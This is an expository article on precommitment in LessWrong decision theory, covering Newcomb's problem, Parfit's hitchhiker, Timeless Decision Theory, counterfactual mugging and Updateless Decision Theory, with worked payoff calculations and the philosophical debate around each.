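# Precommitment in LessWrong decision theory: Parfit's hitchhiker, Newcomb's problem and updatelessness

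## The problems and the reason to bind oneself in advance

In decision theory, precommitment is a step that an agent takes beforehand to fix one of its own later choices. Examples include a contract with a penalty clause, an irrevocable resolution (if anyone can make one), and a change that a computer program makes to its own code. In some problems, an agent does better by committing to an act that it will not want to perform when the time comes. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou opens *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* with a puzzle about commitment, which is that it looks redundant if the agent will later prefer the act anyway, and irrational if the agent will prefer something else.

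From 2008 on, writers around LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality, argued that these problems expose a fault in the standard theories of rational choice. They said a well-designed agent would pick the right act on the spot, without needing to bind itself. Their case rests largely on two stories older than the forum, one about a pair of boxes and the other about a traveller in a desert.

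### Two theories of choice

Under both standard theories, an agent should maximize expected utility. For each act, it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the act with the highest total. The theories differ in which probability they use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of the outcome given the news that the agent performs the act, so an EDT agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that the act would bring the outcome about, so a CDT agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this dependence as "causal rather than merely evidential".

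CDT and EDT usually agree, because an act is usually evidence about its own effects and nothing else that matters. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) gives an invented medical case in which they disagree. Of people who chew gum, 90% die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. The difference is due to a gene whose carriers are prone to abscesses and also tend to chew gum. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die; among non-carriers, 8% of chewers and 11% of abstainers do. Gum protects both groups, so the CDT agent chews it, which seems sensible. On the standard reading of EDT, the EDT agent doesn't chew gum, because chewing would be evidence that it carries the gene.

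### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that has troubled CDT most, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), the artificial intelligence researcher who founded LessWrong, presented the forum's version in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. A predictor called Omega sets two boxes in front of a person and flies away. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take both boxes or only box B. Omega has put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the person would take only box B, and it has been right in all 100 observed games.

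The puzzle remains even if the predictor is much less accurate, for example if Omega is right about 90% of the people who take one box ("one-boxers") and 90% of those who take both ("two-boxers").

| | Box B full | Box B empty | Average with a 90% predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |

The one-boxer finds box B full nine times in ten, for an average of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. The two-boxer finds it full one time in ten, for an average of 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. An EDT agent compares these averages and takes one box. It would do the same if Omega were barely better than chance, since one-boxing has the higher average whenever Omega is right more than 50.05% of the time.

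A CDT agent compares the entries within each column because Omega has gone and nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether box B is full or empty. If *p* is the agent's probability that box B is full, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth more whatever *p* is. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument.

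Neither calculation contains a mistake, which is why the dispute has lasted. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

Suppose the agent hears about the game a day before Omega makes its prediction, and can sign a contract that will force it to take only box B. Signing comes before the prediction and helps to cause it, so this time the CDT agent does count the effect on box B. It expects $900,000 if it signs and $101,000 if it doesn't, because it knows that without the contract it will take both boxes. If it values every dollar equally, it will pay up to $799,000 for the contract. Once Omega has made its prediction, the same agent, with the same wants and the same theory, would pay nothing for the contract, and would pay up to $1,000 to get out of it if it had already signed.

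A CDT agent would never pay to bind itself to abstain from the gum, however, because no promise made today can change the genes it was born with. Yudkowsky (2010) uses this contrast to argue that Newcomb's problem and the gum problem differ in structure, although many two-boxers treat them as the same problem.

Causal theorists agree that anyone who can bind themselves to one box before the prediction should do so. They don't see this as a problem for their theory, since signing a contract and picking up a box are different acts with different effects. James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, makes the point through an imaginary two-boxer called Rachel, in a passage that Yudkowsky's 2008 essay quotes. Rachel admits to her rich one-boxing friend Irene that she wishes she were Irene's type. But she says that she envies Irene's options, and that taking the $1,000 was right given her own. Yudkowsky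 replies that Rachel envies only Irene's choice, which Rachel could have made too.

His own interest in the matter came from programs that can rewrite themselves, which can precommit easily. A two-boxing program that predicted the game would edit its code to take one box.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The second problem replaces Omega, whom nobody expects to meet, with a driver who is good at reading faces and wants to be paid. In *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, Yudkowsky (2009) describes a traveller in the desert who is running out of water and will soon die when a car pulls up. The traveller and the driver are both perfectly selfish, and both reason perfectly. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist famous for reading facial expressions. He will take the traveller to town if it is in his interest, so he asks whether the traveller will give him $100 from a cash machine when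 they get there.

Once in town, the traveller already has everything the driver had to offer. Paying the $100 would bring nothing in return, so a perfectly selfish traveller would not pay. The traveller can work this out while still in the desert, so saying "yes" would be a lie. Ekman would detect the lie and drive away. The two therefore cannot make a bargain they both would have liked, in which the traveller would live and Ekman would get $100.

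Switching from CDT to EDT does not help. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Yudkowsky describes how each agent would reason on reaching town. The CDT agent keeps its money because it reasons that nothing it does there can cause it to be back in the desert. The EDT agent also keeps its money, because it can already see that it is in town and so paying would bring no further good news. In Newcomb's problem, the EDT agent's choice still gives it evidence about the contents of box B because it has not yet looked inside, whereas the traveller in town has already seen the outcome.

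In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give Parfit's hitchhiker a fee of $1,000, a death that counts as a loss of $1,000,000, and a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy. If she errs equally often with honest and dishonest passengers, a traveller who would pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, while one who would not pay loses $990,000. In the desert, a CDT agent and an EDT agent would each give up to $979,010 for a device that forced them to pay in town, though such devices are rarely available there.

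### What Parfit made of it

The story in *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) is milder, with no expert on faces and no death. Derek Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver and promises "a great reward" for a lift home, payable on arrival. He is "transparent", meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives away any lie, and "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for him. So the stranger does not believe the promise, and Parfit spends the night in the desert.

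Parfit also argues that he could not simply decide to keep his promise, even though deciding to would get him home. His reason is that he knows he will not pay when the time comes, and a person cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do.

Another philosopher, Gregory Kavka, based a puzzle on that difficulty in 1983. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day's illness but no lasting harm. The money arrives before the time for drinking, and the winner need not drink. The puzzle is whether anyone can form the intention, knowing that by the afternoon there will be no reason to carry it out. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's 2009 post wrote that Kavka's puzzle is about whether people can intend something if they also intend to change their minds, while the hitchhiker is about another person's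 prediction. The billionaire pays for an intention, whereas the driver wants the money and would be satisfied with a passenger who could be relied on to pay out of habit.

Parfit argues against the self-interest theory of rationality, on which each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, that his own life go as well as possible. He does not think the desert case refutes the theory, even though the man who never acts against his own interests ends up worse off for being that way. On the theory, a person has most reason to do whatever will be best for himself, and that includes making himself trustworthy, if he can. (Parfit credits the claim that becoming trustworthy is in a person's interest to David Gauthier's 1975 paper "Reason and Maximization".) But when the reformed man gets home and hands over the reward, his act is still irrational by the theory's standards. Parfit calls this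 "rational irrationality".

Parfit uses two cases to argue that a disposition worth acquiring can still lead to irrational acts, so its value doesn't show that the payment is rational. In one, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane so that threats no longer influence him. Taking the drug was rational, even though what he does while insane is irrational.

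The other case is closer to the hitchhiker. Two transparent people share an island. One makes himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and he enslaves the other by threatening to blow the island up. The slave then makes himself into someone who always ignores threats, which is a good gamble because threatening him is now pointless. Unluckily, the master forgets about the change and threatens to blow up the island unless the slave gives him a coconut. The slave refuses, and both die. Parfit says it was rational for the slave to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it when the threat came.

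That is enough to refute the general principle that if it is rational to make oneself believe an act rational, then the act is rational. It settles less about the hitchhiker than it may appear to. The slave's disposition did not prevent the threat, whereas the traveller who pays in town is alive because of his disposition to pay. Parfit allows that there may be other grounds for thinking it rational to keep a costly promise. He also rejects the self-interest theory, which he attacks at length later in the book. Here he claims only that this kind of case does not refute it.

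Yudkowsky's 2009 post makes much the same observation, that a CDT agent that can modify itself and expects to meet such problems will soon stop being a CDT agent. Parfit thinks it harmless for a theory of rationality to recommend becoming someone who acts against it, but Yudkowsky sees this as a reason to look for another theory.

### Ulysses and the resolute chooser

Philosophers and economists already had two remedies for an agent at odds with its later self. Ulysses used the older one. He wants to hear the Sirens and knows that their song will make him steer towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. The literature calls him a sophisticated chooser because he foresees what his later self will do and gives something up to restrict it.

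The weakness of binding oneself in advance is having to pay for it. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper borrows an example from the philosopher Edward McClennen that closely resembles Parfit's hitchhiker. One player decides whether to trust a second, who then decides whether to honour that trust or exploit it. If the first trusts and the second honours, the first gets 4 and the second gets 3. If the first trusts and the second exploits, they get 1 and 4. Without trust, they get 2 each if the second exploits, and 3 and 1 if not. The second player does better by exploiting in either case, so the first withholds trust and each gets 2. If the second player can buy a device that rules out exploiting, the first can safely trust. The second then gets perhaps 2.8, which is more than 2 but less than the full 3 because of the price of the device.

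McClennen's own remedy is the resolute chooser, who makes a plan and carries it out without a rope or a fee. In his game, a resolute second player would get the full 3 if the first player could tell that he was resolute. If the first player cannot tell, the resolution may achieve nothing, or may even hurt the second player, who gets only 1 if he honours a trust that was never given. Ulysses has nobody to convince, so a mental resolution would be enough if he could keep it. The hitchhiker does have to convince the driver, but the driver can read a real resolution in his face.

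It is not obvious that a rational agent can be resolute, or what would make the traveller pay once he is in town, since he still judges that paying is worse for him. Andreou surveys several attempts to explain how resoluteness could be rational. Some philosophers argue that it can be rational not to reopen a settled question. Others hold that we should assess the agent's way of deliberating, and that a beneficial way of deliberating may sometimes lead to an act the agent does not prefer. If rational resoluteness is possible, Andreou suggests, then spending resources on precommitment devices may be needlessly roundabout, and we might need them only to make up for irrational irresolution.

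A causal theorist can object that neither remedy fits Newcomb's problem. The song changes what Ulysses wants, but the CDT agent prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 both the day before the prediction and the day after, and it signs the contract only to influence the predictor. Yudkowsky states this objection himself and does not accept it. He points out that people who decide on the spot to take only box B do just as well as people who bound themselves beforehand, so it is hard to see what the binding was for. He thinks a way of deciding that gives the same answer whenever the agent applies it would be better than resoluteness, because the agent would have no later temptation to resist.

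## Timeless Decision Theory and the case against needing precommitment

Two years before he published a new decision theory, Yudkowsky explained in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* why he wanted one. A CDT program that expected to play Newcomb's game would edit itself to take one box. Yudkowsky asked what the program would do if it expected a game of this kind but didn't know which one. It would have to become an agent that does well at such games in general. He concluded that the program's original decision rule was at fault.

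Yudkowsky's slogan is "Rational agents should WIN." He would look at which agents leave with the most money and work out from them what is reasonable, rather than start from an idea of reasonable choice and ask how reasonable agents fare. An agent's wealth proves little by itself, because the richest agents may have been lucky or someone may have favoured them. Much of his 2010 paper is about when it is fair to judge a way of deciding by its results.

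### When the time of the decision makes no difference

*Timeless Decision Theory* calls a problem time-invariant if an agent who performs a given act at a given time gets the same outcome no matter when it decided on the act. Newcomb's problem is time-invariant because Omega predicts people who choose on the spot as well as it predicts people who bound themselves a week earlier. An agent that pays to decide early in such a problem buys only protection from its own later choice. Yudkowsky calls such an agent dynamically inconsistent, because when it acts it does not choose what it would have chosen in advance for that moment. McClennen's trust game may not be time-invariant, since the first player may be able to check a contract but not the other player's state of mind.

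A causal decision theorist will object that only the early decision helps put the million in the box. Yudkowsky answers with a problem in which an EDT agent could make the same sort of excuse.

He calls it Newcomb's Soda. Experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random. One soda produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. The subjects then choose an ice cream. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who ate chocolate had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda.

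After drinking the soda, an EDT agent values chocolate ice cream at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and vanilla at 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so it eats chocolate. Before the soda arrives, the agent prefers to commit to vanilla. Its commitment is no evidence about which soda it will get, so committing to chocolate is worth $500,000 and committing to vanilla is worth $501,000. The agent would pay up to $1,000 to bind itself to vanilla, although after drinking the soda it would consider vanilla $799,000 worse than chocolate. Yet the payoff for eating vanilla does not depend on when the subject decided.

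The EDT agent could say that its early and late decisions differ because they carry different news. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who rejects this excuse should also reject the CDT agent's excuse that its early and late decisions have different effects. A causal theorist can reply that a chooser should care about effects and not about news, so only the CDT agent's excuse is good. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he has not yet justified judging by outcomes alone, and he holds back his case against CDT until he has.

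He also tried both problems on four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box, and all four settled on vanilla, though one first said chocolate. The sample is tiny, but the three one-boxers followed neither EDT nor CDT. Nozick had suggested in 1993 that people mix the two kinds of reasoning, and that the million outweighs the thousand in Newcomb's problem. That does not explain why the three chose vanilla, because evidential reasoning has the same million in its favor in the soda problem. In both problems, they chose the act they would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

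### Wishing for a different procedure

An agent is reflectively inconsistent if, by its own standards, it wishes it had a different decision procedure. This includes every dynamically inconsistent agent, since such an agent wishes its later self would decide differently, but it also includes others. The broader concept helps Yudkowsky answer causal theorists who deny that the CDT agent's preferences ever reverse. They would find it much harder to deny that the agent, if it thinks about the game in advance, would want its procedure to make an exception for Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky thinks they could deny this only if the agent valued being a CDT agent for its own sake, more than any sum of money.

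But an agent's wish for a different decision procedure does not always count against the one it has. In Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box, a superintelligence offers a parent either box A, containing $1,000, or box B, containing $2,000. It will kill the parent's three-year-old daughter unless the parent chooses by alphabetical order. Taking box A to save the girl is not enough, because the superintelligence reads the parent's thoughts and insists on that exact procedure. A parent who could rewrite their own code would add an alphabetical rule for that hour alone. This does not make choosing alphabetically rational, because the superintelligence is simply prejudiced in favour of one way of thinking.

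Yudkowsky therefore needs a way to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the Alphabetical Box. Bad results are not enough. In the gum problem, carriers who chew gum can foresee that they will do worse than non-carriers who don't, but they envy the non-carriers' genes rather than their choice.

Yudkowsky's test is whether the problem is decision-determined, meaning that the only fact about an agent that affects its payoff is what it chooses, or would choose, in a decision it actually faces at some point. In Newcomb's problem, the person's choice affects the payoff twice, when Omega decides whether to fill box B and when the person takes the boxes. How the person reached the choice makes no difference, so someone who takes only box B because B is a lucky letter also gets the million. The Alphabetical Box and the gum problem fail the test. Newcomb's problem as Nozick published it also fails, because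 his predictor leaves box B empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a coin. Yudkowsky's version drops that condition.

### Gloria

Yudkowsky next imagines Gloria, an agent made for decision-determined problems. She knows the rules, works out what happens to each type of chooser, and makes the same choice as the type that does best. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers do better on average, so she takes one box. Randy, a CDT agent who is watching, assumes she must believe that her choice physically affects the box, because he would have to believe that to take only one himself. Gloria doesn't need this belief, since she could be a short computer program that reads in the rules and picks the choice with the highest average payoff.

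Yudkowsky defines Gloria so that no agent can systematically beat her on these problems. Reena is a CDT agent who always keeps her resolutions. If she hears about the game before Omega makes its prediction, she resolves to take one box and does as well as Gloria. If she first hears about it when the boxes are already in front of her, she thinks it is too late for a resolution to help, so she takes both and almost certainly leaves with $1,000. Gloria, in the same position, takes one box and finds it full, because Omega could predict her reasoning even before she had heard of the game.

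Reena could protect herself by resolving, well before she meets a predictor, to do whatever Gloria would do. But she would then be deciding as Gloria does, and she has to make the resolution in time. Yudkowsky imagines a CDT agent who faces Newcomb's problem on behalf of the whole human species, with a black hole heading for Earth and a device in box B that may deflect it. The agent agrees that everyone would be better off if he were someone who changed procedures on the spot, but he takes both boxes and regrets not having considered the problem earlier.

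In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky calls the need to precommit "an expensive retreat to second-best". The need for advance warning seems a bigger drawback than the difficulty of precommitting. An agent that can edit its own code can bind itself easily, but unlike Gloria, it must be warned first.

### How the theory works

Yudkowsky defines Gloria only for decision-determined problems whose rules she fully knows. Timeless Decision Theory (TDT) is his attempt at a general method that yields the same choices as hers on those problems. He summarizes TDT in *Ingredients* by saying that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the computation it implements, including the output of every other instance of that computation.

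The reasoning behind this starts with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both about to multiply 123 by 456. An observer knows the exact physical state of each but may still not know the answer. If the calculator on Mars then shows 56,088, the observer will expect 56,088 on Venus too, although no signal has had time to pass between them. A standard causal diagram cannot represent this, because it implies that once the observer knows the complete starting state of two separate machines, the display of one is no further evidence about the other. Yudkowsky adds a node for the answer to the multiplication, with arrows to both displays. The node represents the observer's ignorance of the answer, not a number acting on the machines, and this ignorance behaves in the diagram as ignorance of a common cause would.

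He treats decisions in the same way. Suppose that Andy is a human mind running on a computer. The predictor copies him at 7 a.m., runs the copy through the game, and fills box B if the copy takes only box B. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. He and the copy are two instances of one computation, like the two calculators. If Andy follows CDT, he asks what would happen if he took one box while the copy's choice stayed the same, which is like imagining that the same multiplication has different answers on Mars and Venus. If he follows TDT, he asks what would happen if the computation had a different output, which would change both his choice and the copy's. Box B is full if the output is "one box" and empty if it is "both boxes", so he takes one box and gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.

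TDT maximizes expected utility, as EDT and CDT do, and differs from them only in the probability it uses.

| | Probability of outcome *o* when the agent considers act *a* | Newcomb's problem | Gum | Newcomb's Soda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | P(*o*), given the news that the agent does *a* | One box | Don't chew | Chocolate |
| CDT | P(*o*), if an intervention set the act to *a* | Both boxes | Chew | Vanilla |
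| TDT | P(*o*), if an intervention set the computation's output to *a* | One box | Chew | Vanilla |

A TDT agent chews gum because its genes do not depend on the output of its computation. If it imagines the output "don't chew", it must also imagine that everyone who reasons as it does gives up gum. They would all have the same genes but would get more abscesses.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that this method is strange. A fixed computation has only one possible output, so a TDT agent that considers two options imagines at least one logical impossibility. He therefore objects to CDT agents imagining worlds they could already recognize as impossible, in which Andy and his exact copy disagree, rather than to their imagining impossible worlds at all. A TDT agent, by contrast, does not yet know which of its options is impossible.

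TDT was also unfinished. In the 2010 paper Yudkowsky postpones formalizing the procedure, and in *Ingredients* he admits that he has no full account of how to draw the diagram when computations are only loosely related. For a predictor that is usually right, he draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability to it. With a 90% predictor, this gives expected payoffs of $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, but he calls the reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc". This gap is serious because anyone who predicts people in real life does it without an exact copy of them. Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the idea in 2017 under the name Functional Decision Theory.

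### Paying the driver

Yudkowsky says in his entry on Parfit's hitchhiker that a TDT agent would pay "even without the updateless feature", meaning without setting aside what it has learned. The problem looks harder for TDT than Newcomb's problem does, because the traveller already knows she is in town when she has to pay. A TDT agent takes its observations into account, and so does an EDT agent, which keeps its money for that reason.

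His explanation is that the traveller's procedure for choosing in town determines both whether she pays and what she knew about herself in the desert, which Ekman read in her face. If the procedure's output had been "refuse", she reasons, Ekman would have noticed and driven away, and she would have died. That is far worse than losing the fare, so she pays.

Knowing that she is in town does not interfere with the traveller's calculation, because she is there partly as a result of the procedure. When she imagines the procedure giving a different output, she also lets the consequences change, including her being in town. A person in a lit room can similarly work out that it would be dark if nobody had pressed the switch. The traveller does the same calculation in the desert and in town, so Ekman can believe her without her needing to make a resolution or overcome temptation.

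This works because her own choice helped bring her to town. TDT offered no solution when the fact an agent learned was the result of a coin toss. Yudkowsky's 2009 post lists this case among the problems he could not solve.

A real driver's judgment, unlike Omega's, also depends on things other than what the traveller will decide. Some people blush more easily than others, and some sincerely believe they will pay and then don't. A traveller might do best with a procedure that made her wrongly certain she would pay. Yudkowsky accepts in the 2010 paper that the real-life case is therefore not purely decision-determined, and that Gloria has no answer to it. He argues that CDT still has a problem, because a CDT agent miscalculates if its face reveals anything at all about what it will do. That is true, but a small error often doesn't change the choice. If one-boxers found box B full only 0.01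 percentage points more often than two-boxers, the difference would be worth $100, and Gloria would take both boxes too.

A CDT agent might also keep its word to protect its reputation. If drivers judged travellers only by their past behaviour, this would be a good CDT reason to pay. Yudkowsky replies that the reason disappears when the agent knows which game is last. In a series of five Newcomb games, a CDT agent would take both boxes in the fifth, since there is no later game in which its reputation matters. A predictor that can work this out leaves box B empty in the fifth game whatever happened before. The agent then has no reason to take only box B in the fourth game, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier game.

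### If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, both two-boxers, answered this question in 1978 by saying that if a good predictor "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded". David Lewis, also a two-boxer, quotes them in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* and agrees. He says there was no million for him to take by the time he chose, because the riches "were reserved for the irrational". He prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, so that nobody thinks the irrational choice causes the reward.

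Joyce's Rachel answers similarly that she envies Irene's options, not her choice. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer called Chloe object that it is unfair to compare the long-run wealth of people who had different opportunities. In another version of the paper, Chloe concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create over the long run, not the wealth they end up with. A two-boxer could add that the one-boxer did not create the million, which was in the box before she touched it.

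Yudkowsky replies that the predictor neither rewards nor punishes rationality. It fills the box for anyone who is going to take only that box, for whatever reason. Similarly, the driver in the desert would spend $20 on food and petrol to rescue the traveller and wants $100 in return, so he leaves non-payers behind because they would cost him money. Yudkowsky therefore thinks Rachel could simply have chosen as Irene did.

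A defender of causal decision theory (CDT) can argue that Newcomb's problem is unfair, using a test that Yudkowsky himself describes. He calls a problem action-determined if its mechanism depends only on acts that the agent has already performed. No agent can do better than a CDT agent on such problems, and a CDT agent facing them never wants to bind itself or to have a different decision procedure. Newcomb's problem is not action-determined, because Omega responds to a choice that the person has not yet made. By this test, it is as unfair to CDT agents as the Alphabetical Box is to people who think about consequences.

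Yudkowsky has good reasons to prefer his test. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, and Gloria does as well as a CDT agent on all the action-determined ones. His test excludes other facts about the agent, such as its genes or its style of thinking. In real life, people also treat each other according to what they expect each other to do.

These are reasons to want to be Gloria, but they do not show that it is rational to leave the $1,000 behind once the boxes are there. Whenever Gloria and Randy face the same boxes, he leaves with $1,000 more than she does. Yudkowsky would say that this comparison is irrelevant because Randy will rarely find box B full, while a causal theorist would say that it is the only comparison that matters to someone standing in front of the boxes. Under Yudkowsky's test, the contents of box B are among the things a person's decision determines,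 but a causal theorist denies that those contents should affect the choice. Using the test to prove that two-boxing is irrational therefore assumes what is in dispute.

Yudkowsky claims only that CDT agents are reflectively inconsistent on a class of problems that includes some real ones, and that they would wish to be like Gloria unless they valued CDT for its own sake. He writes that he cannot say he has shown CDT to be "irrational".

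TDT also turned out to need the same kind of protection. A commenter on *Ingredients* proposed a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players each get 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. Someone submits a program to play against TDT programs, which have its code but assign a 50% chance to facing another TDT program instead. If the submitted program follows CDT, each TDT program calculates an average payoff of 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. The CDT program defects and gets 6, whereas a TDT program in its place would have cooperated and got 5. A TDT agent would therefore submit a CDT program, and would rewrite itself to defect if it had to play in person. Yudkowsky suggested in TDT's defence that this game falls outside the class of problems for which he had claimed reflective consistency,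 because the TDT programs respond to how their opponent decides as well as to what it decides.

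## Counterfactual mugging, transparent boxes and Updateless Decision Theory

A TDT agent pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker because its own way of choosing helped bring it to town. In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov, a regular LessWrong contributor, described a case where the agent's way of choosing plays no part in bringing about its situation. In his *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega appears and says it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given $10,000, but only to someone who would have paid the $100 after tails. Omega is honest, and it can predict what people would have done in situations that never arose.

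Paying now achieves nothing, because the coin has landed and the $10,000 is not coming. Before the toss, though, being someone who would pay is worth an average of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while being someone who would refuse is worth $0.

Anyone who heard about the game before the toss could bind themselves to pay, for example with a contract that costs them $1,000 if they refuse Omega. Nesov rules this out by stipulating that the person learns about the game and the result of the toss at the same moment. He also stipulates that Omega will never come back, so paying can't earn anything in later rounds, and that the coin is deterministic, so quantum mechanics hasn't produced another world where it landed heads. LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging* entry reports general agreement that people who can precommit to paying should do so, but dispute over whether people who didn't precommit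 should pay.

One of Nesov's readers suggested a more everyday version. A company is selling $100 lottery tickets door to door, and only two are left, one of which must win $10,000. The householder is out, so his neighbour Bob buys one on his behalf and picks the loser. Bob wants his $100 back. Some readers thought the householder plainly owed it to him. Others replied that the householder has to go on living next door to Bob, and that Bob might well have handed over the winnings even to someone who would never have repaid him. In Nesov's version, there is no friendship with Omega to preserve, and Omega states that it would have paid the winnings only to someone who would hand over the $100 after losing.

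### Why TDT had no answer

Yudkowsky discussed the same problem, with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*. He thought paying was the only reflectively consistent answer, since an agent that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to accept them. But he admitted, "I don't have a general theory which replies 'Yes'."

When the hitchhiker imagines her computation outputting "refuse", she must also imagine that the driver left her in the desert. In counterfactual mugging, the coin still shows tails when the agent imagines refusing, because the agent has no effect on how the coin lands. Its computation does affect whether Omega would have paid it $10,000 after heads, but the agent has seen tails and now gives heads a probability of zero. The $10,000 therefore adds nothing to the expected value of paying, and the agent compares losing $100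 with losing nothing.

Yudkowsky wanted the agent to decide as if it didn't know how the coin had landed, and then act on that decision even though it did know. He could describe this informally but had no algorithm for it. In November 2010, forum users were still unsure what TDT implied. A reply in *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* called the theory "underspecified" and said that Nesov thought one could set it up by hand to pay, which others doubted.

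### Transparent boxes

Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) and Yudkowsky's 2009 post both describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which box B is transparent. Omega puts the million in box B only if it predicts that the person will take box B alone whether it looks full or empty, and 1% of its predictions are wrong. The person sees what is in the box before choosing, so a policy consists of one choice for a full box and one for an empty box, which makes four possible policies. If Omega's error rate is the same for all of them, they pay as follows.

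| Policy | If box B is full | If box B is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take only B | $1,000,000 (99%) | $0 (1%) | $990,000 |
| Always take both | $1,001,000 (1%) | $1,000 (99%) | $11,000 |
| Only B if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 (1%) | $1,000 (99%) | $10,990 |
| Both if full, only B if empty | $1,001,000 (1%) | $0 (99%) | $10,010 |

The best policy earns far more on average than the others, but one time in a hundred it requires a person to take only a box they can see is empty and leave $1,000 behind. This requirement comes from Drescher's rule for filling the box. In a common variant, Omega fills box B if it expects the person to take only B on seeing it full. The best policy is then to take only B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, which averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

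CDT and EDT agents take both boxes in every version, since they can see what is in box B when they choose. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people think this is rational, but argue that leaving the $1,000 beside a full box is equivalent to paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. They suspect that people react differently because one story emphasizes the money and the other emphasizes dying of thirst. Parfit's hitchhiker has no counterpart to a visibly empty box, because the traveller decides whether to pay only after she has been rescued.

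They also point out that CDT and EDT agents would both precommit to taking one box if someone warned them about the game. An EDT agent averages $990,000 against this predictor when box B is opaque and $11,000 when it is transparent, so it would pay up to $979,000 to have someone paint over the glass before Omega made its prediction. This conflicts with the usual assumption in economics that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something.

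### Wei Dai's proposal

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, offered a general rule in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009), which he wrote partly because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish TDT soon. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program that can access its own source code and receives all its memories and sense data as input. The universe is a larger program that runs the agent's program at various points. When the agent chooses an output for a given input, it determines what happens wherever the universe runs it on that input, and wherever something else, such as a predictor, works out the same answer.

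Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a few lines of code. (His Omega asks for money after heads, but the sides are swapped here to match Nesov's version.) The agent starts with $100. If the coin lands tails, the code runs the agent and subtracts $100 if the output is "give". If the coin lands heads, the code runs Omega's prediction of what the agent would have output after tails, and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give". An agent that gives ends up with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses ends up with $100 either way. Giving has the higher average even if Omega is a poor predictor, as long as Omega is more than one percentage point more likely to predict "give" for agents that give than for agents that refuse.

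When the agent learns that the coin landed tails, it still considers the half of the code that deals with heads. It uses the observation to identify which of its outputs it is choosing, but continues to weight each outcome by its prior probability. This is why the theory came to be called Updateless Decision Theory (UDT).

Despite the name, an updateless agent still uses evidence. Dai's second example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each ball is drawn, the agent gives the probability that it will be red, and better predictions score higher. The best rule by the prior is to answer with the share of red balls still in the urn, so the agent says 1/2 at first, and 4/9 if the first ball is red. An agent that updated in the ordinary way would give the same answers. The two methods differ only when what the agent would do after one observation affects its payoff in a world where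 it observes something else.

### Acts and whole policies

Dai's original rule, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one act at a time. He found a fault in it and published a correction, UDT 1.1, in February 2010.

| Theory | What the agent does after observing *x* |
|---|---|
| EDT | The act with the highest expected utility, given *x* |
| UDT 1.0 | The act with the highest expected utility by the prior, if the agent performs it whenever it observes *x* |
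| UDT 1.1 | Whatever the best policy assigns to *x*, where the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility by the prior |

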